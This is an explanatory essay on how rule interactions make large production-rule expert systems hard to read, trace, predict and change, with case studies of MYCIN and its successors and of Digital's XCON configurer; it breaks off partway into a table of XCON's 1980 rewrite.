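# Why large hand-written rule bases become hard to understand

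## How rule-based programs run and what understanding one means

A rule-based program works by applying if-then statements that people have written by hand. Such a statement is usually called a production rule, or simply a rule, and all the rules in a program make up its rule base. Since the 1970s programmers have used rules to build expert systems, which do a specialist's task, such as diagnosing an infection, with knowledge that someone has written down as rules or facts. The method is still in everyday use. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, the manual for a current rule engine, lists mortgage eligibility, fault-finding, parcel tracking and the legality of market trades as typical applications.

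Much of the appeal of rule-based programs is that their rules are easy to read. A rule about low incomes can read almost like the sentence in the regulation behind it, because its symbols have ordinary names. People therefore long expected these programs to stay understandable as they grew. Many of those that reached thousands of rules became hard to understand, and much of the difficulty came from how the rules interacted when the program ran.

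### Match, select, fire

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a rule-based program into the rules, a store of current facts, usually called working memory, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. In a benefits office, working memory might hold the items "income is low" and "claimant is a student". Each rule has conditions, which the interpreter compares with working memory, and actions. The actions add, change or remove items in working memory, or have some effect outside the program, such as printing a letter.

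The interpreter goes round a loop. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes it for OPS5, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon University:

1. Match: find every rule whose conditions all hold in working memory at this moment.
2. Select: pick one of those rules. If there are none, stop.
3. Fire: carry out the actions of that rule, then go back to step 1.

The text of an ordinary program fixes the order in which it runs, so line five follows line four unless line four calls a named procedure. In a rule-based program, no rule calls another. Davis and King explain that one rule can affect another only by changing working memory, which the interpreter examines afresh on every cycle. Any rule in the program may respond to that change.

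The loop as described runs from facts to conclusions, which is called forward chaining. In a simple example from the Drools manual, one rule adds the item "is an adult" for any person aged 18 or over, and another issues an adult bus pass to anyone with that item. When a person aged 30 is entered, the first rule fires, and its conclusion lets the bus-pass rule match. Apache KIE recommends this use of rule interaction because if the government raises the age of majority to 21, someone changes one rule and the departments that rely on "is an adult" don't need to change theirs.

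Backward chaining starts from a goal and works back to the facts it needs. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the procedure in MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. In the bus pass example, the goal would be to find out whether this person gets an adult pass. The interpreter fetches the rules whose actions bear on that question and checks their conditions. One condition is "is an adult", which working memory does not yet settle, so it becomes a new goal, and the interpreter fetches the rule about age. No rule concludes anything about a person's age, so the program asks the user. MYCIN keeps an index of which rules conclude what, so Shortliffe could add a rule without spelling out its links to the old ones.

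Davis and King thought backward chaining was easier to follow than forward chaining because it resembles a way people reason. They had more doubts about forward chaining when step 2 uses an elaborate procedure. Much of the trouble in forward-chaining programs begins in that step.

### When several rules match at once

Conflict resolution is the procedure that picks which rule fires when several match. The simplest method picks the matching rule that comes first in a fixed list. Other methods choose by a priority number the programmer gives each rule, by how recently the matching facts arrived, or by how specific the rule is. In the most basic sense, one rule is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more.

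Forgy argued for preferring the more specific rule because it applies in fewer cases and so is more likely to suit them. A programmer can then write a general rule for what normally happens and a specific rule for the exception, without either rule referring to the other. Forgy also expected this preference to make it easy for programmers to add rules to an existing set and have them fire at the right time.

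Actual interpreters combine these criteria. The standard OPS5 strategy first discards any rule that has already fired on the same facts, which prevents endless repetition. It then prefers rules that match more recent facts, then rules with more tests in their conditions, and breaks any remaining tie arbitrarily. W3C's *Conflict Resolution Strategies* describes a commercial engine, ILOG JRules, that also begins by discarding what has already fired but then applies priority numbers before recency. CLIPS, a rule language developed at NASA, offers seven strategies. According to CLIPS's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, the default puts the most recently matched rule on top, regardless of how specific it is.

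### Three correct rules and a lost case

Suppose a benefits office starts with rules A and B, and later adds C.

- A: if "decide this case" is in working memory and the claimant's income is low, grant aid and remove "decide this case".
- B: if "decide this case" is in working memory, the claimant's income is low and the claimant is a student, refuse aid and remove "decide this case".
- C: if "decide this case" is in working memory, the claimant's income is low, the claimant is a student and the claimant has children, refer the claimant to the children's office and remove "decide this case".

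The item "decide this case" is control knowledge, meaning knowledge of what to do when, rather than a fact about the claimant. A low-income student matches both A and B. B fires first because it is more specific, and it overrides A by removing the item. Otherwise, A would fire next and grant the aid that B had just refused.

Now a low-income student with children applies. The children's office pays a separate allowance, and the benefits office still owes this claimant a decision on aid. All three rules match. C fires because it is the most specific, makes the referral and removes the item "decide this case". A and B require that item, so they no longer match on the next cycle. No other rule matches, and the program stops. This claimant, like every other low-income student with children, gets a referral but no decision on aid.

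This also happens in OPS5, even though it considers recency before specificity. If each item is a separate entry in working memory, C matches the same facts as B plus one more. OPS5 compares the two lists of facts from newest to oldest. It selects C either because the extra fact is newer than the fact at the same position in B's list, or because B's list runs out first.

Under backward chaining, the rule base would still be faulty, but in a different way. Suppose the goal is "what is the decision on aid?" and the removals are taken out because they would serve no purpose. The interpreter would fetch A and B but not C, which concludes nothing about aid. If it ran every rule it fetched, as MYCIN's interpreter generally did, it would both grant the aid and refuse it.

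### Four tests of understanding

Whether someone who has read A, B and C understands the program depends on which of four tests understanding requires. A rule base is *readable* if a person can tell what a single rule says from its text, *traceable* if a person can follow what happened in a past run, *predictable* if a person can foresee what the program will do with a new case, and *changeable* if a person can alter, add or delete a rule without unforeseen effects elsewhere. Changeability is close to what Davis and King call modularity. Their "visibility of behavior flow", the ease of grasping overall behaviour by watching the program or reviewing its rules, covers both traceability and predictability.

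An official with no training in programming could read each of the three rules, check it against the regulations and approve it. A reader can also spot a mistake inside a single rule without running the program. For example, the Drools manual has a sample rule named "Application was made this year" that marks an application invalid if its date falls *after* 1 January 2009, apparently the reverse of what the name suggests. But the text of a rule does not always give its whole meaning. As written, rule A grants aid on low income alone, yet in the running program it applies only to people who are not students. That condition comes from the combination of rule B, the preference for specific rules and the removal of an item. Davis and King quote an earlier programmer, Moran, on rules that acquire "implicit conditions" in this way and become shorter but less clear.

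The example is also traceable. A log of the run would have two entries, the first showing that A, B and C matched and C fired, and the second that nothing matched. Anyone who read the log would find the fault in a minute or so, but someone has to read it, because the program did not crash or print an error. It stopped when no rule matched, which is also how a successful run ends.

Predicting the outcome is much harder, even with only three rules, because it depends on the interpreter as well as the rules. Say a programmer loads the three rules into CLIPS with its default setting, puts "decide this case" into working memory, and then enters the other facts in the order income, student, children. C matches last, so it goes to the top and fires, and the case is lost as before. If the programmer enters income last instead, all three rules begin to match at the same moment. Their order is then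 arbitrary, and the manual warns programmers not to depend on it, so the claimant may get aid, a refusal or no decision. If the programmer keeps the first order of entry but chooses the "breadth" strategy, under which older matches go first, A fires and the student gets the aid.

Covrigaru and Kieras (1987) gave two reasons why most rule-based systems were hard to program. One was that complex conventions for selecting rules and preventing repeats left the programmer unsure when a given rule would fire. Documentation writers can also get the order wrong, even with only two rules. Apache KIE gives an example with two rules in separate groups, one that calculates account balances and one that prints them, and explains that the calculation rule fires first. Red Hat's *Execution control in the decision engine* gives the same rules and the same controlling code but says the printing rule fires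 first. Apache KIE's order follows from the mechanism, because the group that receives the focus last goes on top of the stack.

Davis and King argue that the design of rule-based programs makes them hard to understand. Facts and control items share one memory, and the interpreter reconsiders all of it on every cycle, so a reader working out the behaviour from the text must keep all of working memory in mind and scan every rule at each step. They illustrate this with a program of five rules that adds two single-digit numbers. The rules need odd-looking conditions and a marker used only to stop a rule from firing twice, while an ordinary language can do the same job with a short loop that a beginner can follow. If the fifth rule is moved to the front of the list, the program does not add the numbers.

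The example completely fails the test of being changeable. Adding C stopped B from giving students with children the decision it used to give them, even though nobody edited A or B. This is a rule interaction, an effect that arises because one rule enables, blocks or overrides another and that is not written in either rule. C does fire at the right time, as Forgy expected of new rules, but its firing has a harmful effect on the other rules.

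Repairing it is less simple than it looks. Apache KIE notes that executing one rule may remove another from the waiting list, and suggests priority numbers among the ways to avoid this. But if B has a higher priority than C, B refuses the aid and removes the item, so C no longer matches and the claimant gets a decision but no referral. The better repair is to delete the removal from C. C then fires and leaves the item in place, and B fires next. The result is correct, but only because OPS5 does not let C fire twice on the same facts. If the office kept income, student status and children together in one record, and C also noted the referral there, C would keep firing forever, because each firing would modify the record and OPS5 treats a modified record as new.

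Davis and King point out that many rule-based programs keep behaving reasonably as rule after rule is removed, whereas losing one procedure generally cripples an ordinary program. This made early development pleasant, but a program can behave reasonably without behaving correctly. If someone deletes rule B, the office's program keeps running and grants aid to students whom the regulations exclude. An ordinary program with a missing procedure would have failed visibly.

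All of this happened with three rules, which a careful person can work through on paper. Three rules form three pairs in which one rule might disturb the other, and a thousand rules form 499,500. Most of those pairs don't interact, but a maintainer needs some way of knowing which ones do. Runs also grow longer. McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that a 772-rule program for configuring computer orders, later known as XCON, fired 1,056 rules on an average test order, and that after a typical rule any of three others might come next. A log of that length is still a complete record, but it takes more than a minute to read. For large rule bases, the question is therefore which of the four properties symbolic form ensures, and up to what size.

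## MYCIN and the reasons its rules left out, 1975–1987

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, had a few hundred rules and is an early example of why rule bases become hard to understand. Its builders at Stanford University chose rules partly so that doctors could understand the program, and they wrote down why they expected this to work. A few years later one of them, William Clancey, tried to teach medical students from the same rules and found that readers needed a good deal of knowledge that the rules did not contain.

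### The case for rules in 1975

Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, described MYCIN when it had about 200 rules. MYCIN recommended drugs for patients with bacteria in the blood, often before the laboratory had identified the organism, which could take two days or more. A doctor who could not see the basis for such advice could only accept or reject it outright. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. The need for explanations was one of the main reasons for choosing rules over statistics. A statistical program could list a disease, some symptoms and their probabilities, but Davis and colleagues doubted that it could show a doctor the steps connecting them.

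A typical MYCIN rule, put into English, is that if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is bacteroides. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. A value of 1 means certainty.

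Davis and colleagues intended each rule to hold one piece of medical knowledge and to state in its conditions everything it depended on, so that a reader could judge it without reading the others. An author could also add a new rule without changing the existing ones. All the rules had the same form and drew on the same 24 standard tests, so other parts of the program could process them as data. One part translated them into English, and another searched them to answer a doctor's questions. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, an account from inside the project, reports that the medical experts could examine and criticise the rules without difficulty.

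Davis and colleagues also admitted that rules with more than about six conditions became unwieldy, that a few rules were obscure to a newcomer even in English, and that it was sometimes hard to turn a sequence of steps into rules that would produce it under backward chaining. They stated openly that their approach to explanation assumed that displaying a rule or part of the chain of rules is a reasonable way to explain what the program did.

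### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

When MYCIN prompted for information, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. This took the doctor one step up the tree of goals that backward chaining creates, to the rule that required the information. Typing HOW took the doctor down the tree, to the rules that had settled a goal or might settle it.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three replies:

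1. The answer will help to settle whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is certainly not immunosuppressed.
2. That will help to settle whether Smith has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has certainly not received them.
3. That will help to find the organisms causing the infection. Rule 543 links steroids to three of them, and MYCIN has already established its other conditions.

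The doctor then answers no. After the consultation, the doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. The program responds that Rule 543 could have used this fact, but that the rule's fourth condition was already known to be false. When the doctor asks how the program determined this, it cites Rule 395 and the number of the question about compromised hosts.

The explanation program composed these replies on request by combining the text of the rules with MYCIN's record of which rules it had tried and what became of each. The doctor could also move up the tree in larger steps. WHY 3, for example, covered about a third of the distance to the top, not counting rules that merely stated definitions. By 1975 Davis and colleagues found it easier to ask the program what it had done than to trace the code by hand.

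The trace of Smith's case also contains a rule interaction that a busy doctor could miss. MYCIN never asked about steroids. The doctor answered "no" to a broad question about weak defences, and two rules turned that answer into certainty that Smith had received no steroids. If a doctor forgot about a steroid prescription when answering the broad question, MYCIN would not apply Rule 543 to that patient. The doctor could find the reason in the record, but only by thinking to ask for it.

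### Repairing the rules in conversation

Davis used the same kind of record to help experts correct the rule base. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that takes an expert back through a consultation that went wrong. In the worked example, MYCIN wrongly lists Pseudomonas as a likely cause of an infection and misses two other organisms.

TEIRESIAS first displays Rule 184, which concluded Pseudomonas and applies only when the organism's category is unknown. The expert replies that MYCIN should have determined that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have concluded this and marks the condition on which each failed. The expert approves of both rules, so a rule must be missing, and the expert types one in. This new rule, Rule 383, lets MYCIN determine the category, so Rule 184 no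 longer fires and MYCIN no longer concludes Pseudomonas. Another rule, which needs the category, now fires and adds the two missing organisms.

One new rule had corrected three errors. Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule, so a simple repair was bound to exist, but the example shows that one addition can have several effects. Rule 184 depends on the failure of every rule that could conclude a category, including rules not yet written, so an unsuitable new rule could have caused several errors in the same way. TEIRESIAS reran the consultation after the change because this usually took less effort than working out the effect of one rule on one case. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the project also stored earlier cases that the program had handled well and used them to check changes. Davis left open the harder problem of finding how a new rule affects the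 rest of a large rule base. Later programs for checking consistency and completeness addressed that problem.

MYCIN's experts had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. TEIRESIAS therefore required anyone who wrote a rule to type a reason for it. For Rule 383, Davis wrote that the program had failed to realise it could conclude the category, and that this had allowed Rule 184 to reach a wrong conclusion. This explains why the rule base needed another rule, but not why a blood infection that entered through the gut points to Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS had even proposed the condition about the gut itself, because similar rules usually had one, and the expert agreed.

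A MYCIN rule could also include references to the medical literature and, if the rule was complicated, a free-text justification. People could read these notes, but the interpreter did not use them to draw conclusions.

### A student's reasonable answer

By 1979 MYCIN had about 450 rules. If each was a self-contained piece of expert knowledge, a student should have been able to learn from them. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, a program built to teach from these rules. The student acts as the consultant, asking for facts about a patient and proposing causes, while GUIDON compares these steps with MYCIN's work on the same case.

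Clancey kept the knowledge of teaching in a separate set of about 200 rules, so GUIDON could also teach from other rule bases. Adapting it to SACON, which advised on structural engineering, took about an hour. But Clancey had already concluded in 1979 that MYCIN's rules were "not sufficient in themselves" for teaching, and had added notes that justified individual rules and grouped them into patterns.

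Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls one exchange as pivotal. A student working on the case of a 34-year-old suggested Neisseria meningitidis, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this conclusion. MYCIN did have a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with Neisseria, but the rule had not fired because MYCIN had not yet settled its other conditions. GUIDON could not recognise that the student had identified the medically important part of the rule.

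GUIDON could not have solved this by accepting every condition that held. Another rule links a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic with Diplococcus, a different bacterium. The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and is not evidence for Diplococcus. In the first rule, age is medical evidence, but the notation is the same, so a reader can tell the two uses apart only by already knowing something about children and disease.

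### The steroids rule and the tetracycline rule

Rule 543, the steroids rule, has four conditions: the infection to be treated is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is circumstantial rather than from direct laboratory observation, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas (0.1).

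The missing reason, according to Clancey, is that steroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body, such as those in the rule, cause an infection. Rule 395 comes closest to containing this reason, since its step from "not immunosuppressed" to "no steroids" makes sense only if steroids suppress immunity. But MYCIN's rule language could not label that link as a cause, because it used the same if-then form for causes, definitions and social conventions. The knowledge base also did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

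Clancey went through the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis and wrote a program to explain them. The program ignored conditions that only established the context, such as the first three in Rule 543, or only filtered out pointless questions. In the vast majority of rules, this left one condition, on which the medical argument depended. The program then related that condition to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies there. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics may draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and that their defences are weak.

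MYCIN had a rule about tetracycline: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) remembers writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. Clancey knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither this chemistry nor the judgement that discoloured teeth are a harm worth avoiding.

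A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide to prescribe the drug anyway if the infection might kill the child. The reason also matters to anyone who maintains the program. Clancey gives the age limit as 8 in 1983 and as 7 in 1993, and a maintainer who found both versions could not tell from the text of the rule which one to use.

Clancey proposed keeping the short rules for solving cases and recording their justifications separately, even though the two would overlap, rather than writing every causal step into the rules. He found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The steps between steroids and E. coli are much the same from one patient to the next, so an expert does not need to go through them each time. Doctors also cannot directly confirm every step in the course of an infection, so a program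 that tried to establish each one would reason inefficiently. Nor is it obvious where an explanation should stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds.

### Meaning hidden in the order

Unlike in ordinary logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" mattered in MYCIN, because the interpreter checked them from first to last and pursued its goals in that order. In Rule 543, the condition about meningitis comes before the one about bacteria, so MYCIN looked for meningitis before it tried to determine what kind it was. The rule's writers chose this order deliberately, to move from general diagnoses to specific ones, but the program contained no record of the choice and could not explain it.

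Some rules existed mainly to control others. Rule 92, which started a consultation, has three conditions: gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for further organisms. Its action is to determine the best therapy. Although written as an if-then rule, it works as a procedure whose steps call up other rules. The consultation followed a sensible overall plan, but nobody had written it down in the program. Clancey recovered it by drawing the tree of goals beneath Rule 92 and listing the goals in the order in which MYCIN settled them. MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection and what kind it was, then whether the cultures were contaminated and what was growing in them, and finally considered bacteria that the cultures had not revealed.

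The order of different rules for the same goal, however, meant nothing. MYCIN tried them by number, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. One consultation moved from neurosurgery to crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infections caught in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. A student trying to learn diagnosis from these questions could easily look for a strategy that wasn't there.

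Davis and colleagues had wanted the order of questions to reflect medical reasons rather than programming ones. In some places it did, as when the project added standard opening questions about each new culture after doctors complained about the order. Because MYCIN generally tried every rule relevant to a goal, an arbitrary order did less harm to its diagnoses than to its value as a model of how to reason.

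### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey responded by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge that surround a rule such as Rule 543:

- *Strategy* is a plan for which possibilities to consider and in what order. Looking for factors that widen the range of possible causes is one example.
- *Structure* is the classification that lets a strategy find the relevant rules. For example, steroid treatment is one way of becoming a compromised host, and compromised hosts are open to unusual organisms.
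- *Support* is the justification for the rule, here the effect of steroids on the immune response.

MYCIN's rules contained much of the strategy and structure in the choice and order of their conditions, but mostly left out the support.

Davis had already tried to express strategy with meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try. One, for pelvic abscesses, favoured trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria. This stated the order in readable text. Clancey objected that it still left out the principle of considering common causes first, and the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae are a more common cause of pelvic infections. If every meta-rule were this specific, many of them would rely on the same principle without stating it.

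Clancey and colleagues therefore reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, with meta-rules that named no disease. They grouped these into tasks, such as pursuing a hypothesis. In that task, the meta-rules direct the program to pursue common causes first, then any unusual ones. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the unusual causes in its classification of diseases, finds gram-negative rods among them, and pursues each cause in turn. A low white blood cell count would be relevant, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, much as a physician would.

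As a result, when a doctor asked why, NEOMYCIN could cite both the rule that needed an answer, as MYCIN could, and the strategy that had led it to consider that rule. Its developers demonstrated that it could generate such explanations in general terms. This showed that the program had access to the information, but only a test on readers could show whether the explanations helped doctors or students understand more.

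NEOMYCIN left some of its strategy implicit. The order of its meta-rules made it consider alternatives at the same level before more specific diseases, and Clancey acknowledged that this preference was implicit in the ordering. The difficulty therefore remained, but in a smaller, higher-level set of rules. Clancey later generalised the program into HERACLES, a reusable framework for what Clancey called heuristic classification.

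### Justifications as records of design

In 1983 Clancey treated support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of why people wrote a rule as they did and what had been wrong with the earlier version when they used it. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a justification is useful for improving the program but does not prove the rule correct.

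This makes Davis's note on Rule 383 seem more useful. TEIRESIAS stored it with the author's name, the date and the patient whose case had prompted the change, so a later maintainer could see which failure the rule was meant to fix. The maintainer would still need the medical reason to judge whether the rule fixed it well.

Clancey also changed his mind about whether better notation could keep meanings stable. In MYCIN, the goal "significance" had grown to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because rule writers attached new rules to it as they needed them. In 1983 he had hoped that a more principled notation would avoid this broadening. Ten years later he thought it was inherent in changing any representation, so tools should record it rather than try to prevent it.

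Making knowledge explicit could also have drawbacks. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for replacing narrow questions with more general ones. If the meta-rule included explicit conditions for doing this, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the finding being rare, the program would need data on how rare each finding was and whether the doctor was in a hurry. It might also fail to apply the meta-rule in other situations where the rule would have helped.

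Clancey still defended the division into strategy, structure and support. The larger change was that he now considered a program a "glass box", open to understanding, only in relation to the practices of the people who use it, and not because of its notation alone. Had he held this view in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases that defeated it and explain why. These are a participant's reflections rather than new experimental results, but they fit the student's argument about Neisseria, where understanding the rule depended on medical knowledge outside it.

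### How understandable MYCIN was

Most of MYCIN's rules were readable enough that experts who did not program could approve or correct them from their English versions. The main exceptions were rules that put a great deal of information into one statement. Rule 500, for example, relates five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four kinds of meningitis, with certainty factors for most of the combinations. An expert summarized it for Clancey in one sentence, saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis.

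MYCIN was more successful at being traceable, at least for diagnosis. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* recounts that the builders found the procedure for choosing drugs hard to express in rules and first coded it in the programming language LISP, so MYCIN could not justify its drug choices the way it justified diagnoses. Clancey later rewrote the procedure as a mixture of rules and an ordinary algorithm designed to support explanations. Traceability thus depended on what the program recorded about its steps and did not require every step to be a rule.

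The evidence that people could predict MYCIN's behaviour is weaker. Backward chaining made the search orderly, and a person could work out which rules might be relevant to a question. But the builders reran whole consultations after a change, which suggests they doubted they could predict its effects by reading the rules.

MYCIN's own team more than doubled the number of rules in about four years, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. Even the work on NEOMYCIN required many hours of consultation with those authors to learn what their conditions and rules were for. Development of MYCIN's medical knowledge base stopped in about 1978, so the program was never maintained for a long period by people who could not consult the original authors.

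## XCON's growth and rewriting, 1978–1989

Unlike MYCIN, XCON, a program for configuring computers, stayed in use for years and passed to new maintainers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University led the work and called the program R1, and Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, renamed it XCON. Digital began using it regularly in January 1980, and by 1987 it had 6,200 rules. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. But its maintainers found it harder and harder to change.

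XCON's developers avoided one of MYCIN's weaknesses from the start by dividing the work into named subtasks and writing the relevant subtask into each rule's conditions. A reader could then see at what stage a rule was meant to apply.

### Completing and laying out an order

Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that Digital had tried several times to automate configuration with ordinary programs and had failed each time. Configuring an order means first adding any missing components that the others need, such as a controller or a cabinet, and then working out where everything goes, down to the slot for each circuit board and the cable for each disk drive. XCON printed the result as diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine.

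Stefik (1995), in a textbook on knowledge systems, explains why configuration is usually much harder than classification, which is what MYCIN did when it identified a likely organism. A classifying program picks one or a few answers from a fixed list. A configuring program may pick any combination of parts, use the same part several times and arrange them in different ways, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

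XCON still did most of its work without trial and error. In a 1980 report, McDermott explained that the program made its decisions in an order that kept later ones from invalidating earlier ones. The main exception was fitting circuit modules into boxes. XCON first tried to place the modules in the best electrical sequence. If they did not fit, it accepted a slightly worse sequence, then any sequence, and finally added another box to the customer's order and started again. Elsewhere, the log of a run contained few abandoned attempts, so it was easier to follow than its length suggests.

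The program's subtasks set the order of its decisions. Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had broken the job into subtasks before McDermott arrived in December 1978, and the program followed the way experts did the work. It looked for missing or mismatched parts, then filled the main cabinets, filled the boxes in the expansion cabinets, attached panels, arranged the cabinets on the floor and chose the cables. The 1980 version divided these stages into 84 smaller subtasks with about eight rules each.

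One rule, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, belongs to the subtask of putting modules into backplanes, which are racks of slots inside a box. It applies when that subtask is current, the next module to place is a multiplexer for connecting terminals, the module has no panel space yet, a suitable backplane has enough free slots, and the backplane's position and electrical load are known. The rule then starts the subtask of checking panel space for a multiplexer.

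A Digital technician could have checked that rule against the manuals, but its role in the program is less clear. From its name, the rule seems to put a module somewhere, but it only starts another subtask, and a reader has to look up the rules for that subtask to learn what happens next. XCON contained no description of what any subtask was for, and McDermott called the names "bare symbols".

Each rule needed two conditions to keep it within its subtask. One required the subtask to be active, and the other required that no subtask had become active more recently. Configuration rules averaged 7.6 conditions, so more than a quarter of their conditions were control knowledge. University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* illustrates this mix of control and configuration knowledge with an invented rule in XCON's style. The rule adds a power supply to a cabinet, but it also removes the goal it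 has just met and creates a goal for the power cord.

### General rules and their exceptions

Within a subtask, XCON relied heavily on the preference for more specific rules. McDermott gives four of the nine rules for assigning power supplies. They concern modules in the main cabinets, including a type called a unibus adaptor, which needs a particular voltage regulator. In shortened form they are:

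- Rule 1: if a module of any type needs a power supply and none is available, add one to the order.
- Rule 2: if a module of any type needs a power supply and one is available, put it in the cabinet.
- Rule 6: if a unibus adaptor needs a power supply and one is available, but the regulator is not, add the regulator to the order.
- Rule 7: if a unibus adaptor needs a power supply, and both a power supply and the regulator are available, put both in the cabinet.

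When XCON reaches an adaptor and has both parts available, Rule 2 and Rule 7 both match, because "any type" in Rule 2 includes adaptors. If Rule 2 fired, the adaptor would get a power supply without its regulator. Rule 7 fires instead because it is more specific, and it uses up the space that Rule 2 would have filled. Like rule A in the benefits example, Rule 2 therefore has an unwritten exception for adaptors.

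This arrangement made XCON easy to extend. If Digital introduced another module with its own regulator, an author could write two new rules modelled on Rules 6 and 7 and leave the existing nine alone. But the new rules would also narrow the cases that Rule 2 covered, without changing its text. Deleting a rule could cause a silent fault, as in the benefits example. Judging by the four rules above, XCON without Rule 7 would still place a power supply but leave the regulator out of the cabinet.

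XCON also depended on the interpreter's preference for more specific rules to end each subtask at the right time. Each subtask had an exit rule whose only conditions were the two about the subtask itself. The exit rule therefore matched as soon as the subtask began, and it fired last only because every other rule in the subtask was more specific. Without this preference, the interpreter could have left a subtask before doing any of the work. The 1980 version had 84 exit rules, which McDermott admitted were an embarrassment, since a single general rule could replace them all.

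### Special cases and early tests

McDermott built the first version in about three person-months, using two configuration manuals and Caruso's account of the subtasks. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. When he demonstrated it at Digital in April 1979, the audience of about 60 doubted that anyone could extend it to very complex orders.

McDermott guessed from the program's mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, three times as many as in April, and the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

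Experts could readily describe the configuration subtasks and their order, but much of the detail occurred to them only when they saw XCON make a mistake. An expert would look at a faulty layout and explain what made it unsuitable and what XCON should have done. This usually produced a rule to correct the fault, along with several others for related situations that the expert was reminded of. The rules therefore accumulated in the order in which people noticed problems, and that order did not show how the finished rule base should be organised.

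In October and November 1979, Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. After each batch, McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected the faults and reran the affected orders with the next batch.

XCON made 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 layouts (76%) were right the first time. McDermott had promised 75%. All the mistakes were easy to fix, and ten concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. The experts were impressed, and Digital decided to put the program to work. People there expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

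It took longer than that. Factory staff who thought XCON had made a mistake filled in a report form, and from May to December 1980 they did so for about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports by cause and found that they fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong description of a component in the database;
- wrong configuration knowledge in the rules;
- missing configuration knowledge;
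- an error in the order as someone had typed it in;
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

The rules were at fault in about two-fifths of the reports. If each report concerned a different order, that is roughly 16% of all orders, well below the headline figure of 40% but still too many for a program that had passed a formal test. McDermott explained that 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so XCON was still inexperienced. The misunderstandings show that staff who worked with XCON's diagrams every day could mistake a correct layout for a wrong one. They are less telling than the rule errors, because the hardware alone was complicated enough to confuse people.

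McDermott compared XCON to a human expert, who needs a long apprenticeship and still makes occasional mistakes afterward. By 1981 Digital had accepted that XCON needed a long apprenticeship, but McDermott suspected that many of the program's supporters still expected it to stop making mistakes.

### The 1980 rewrite and McDermott's verdict

While Digital was deciding who would look after XCON, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon rewrote it from OPS4 into OPS5, a later version of the same language. A plain translation would have taken a few weeks, but the team spent about four person-months because it also wanted to make clear what knowledge the program contained. The program had accumulated rules that duplicated one another or did easy things in a roundabout way. McDermott had also coded two subtasks as fixed LISP procedures instead of rules, because the experts had sworn, wrongly,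 that they had told him everything about those subtasks.

McDermott's approximate figures account for the changes in 1980 as follows.

| Change | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| **Original version** | **750** |
| Exit rules removed | −100 |
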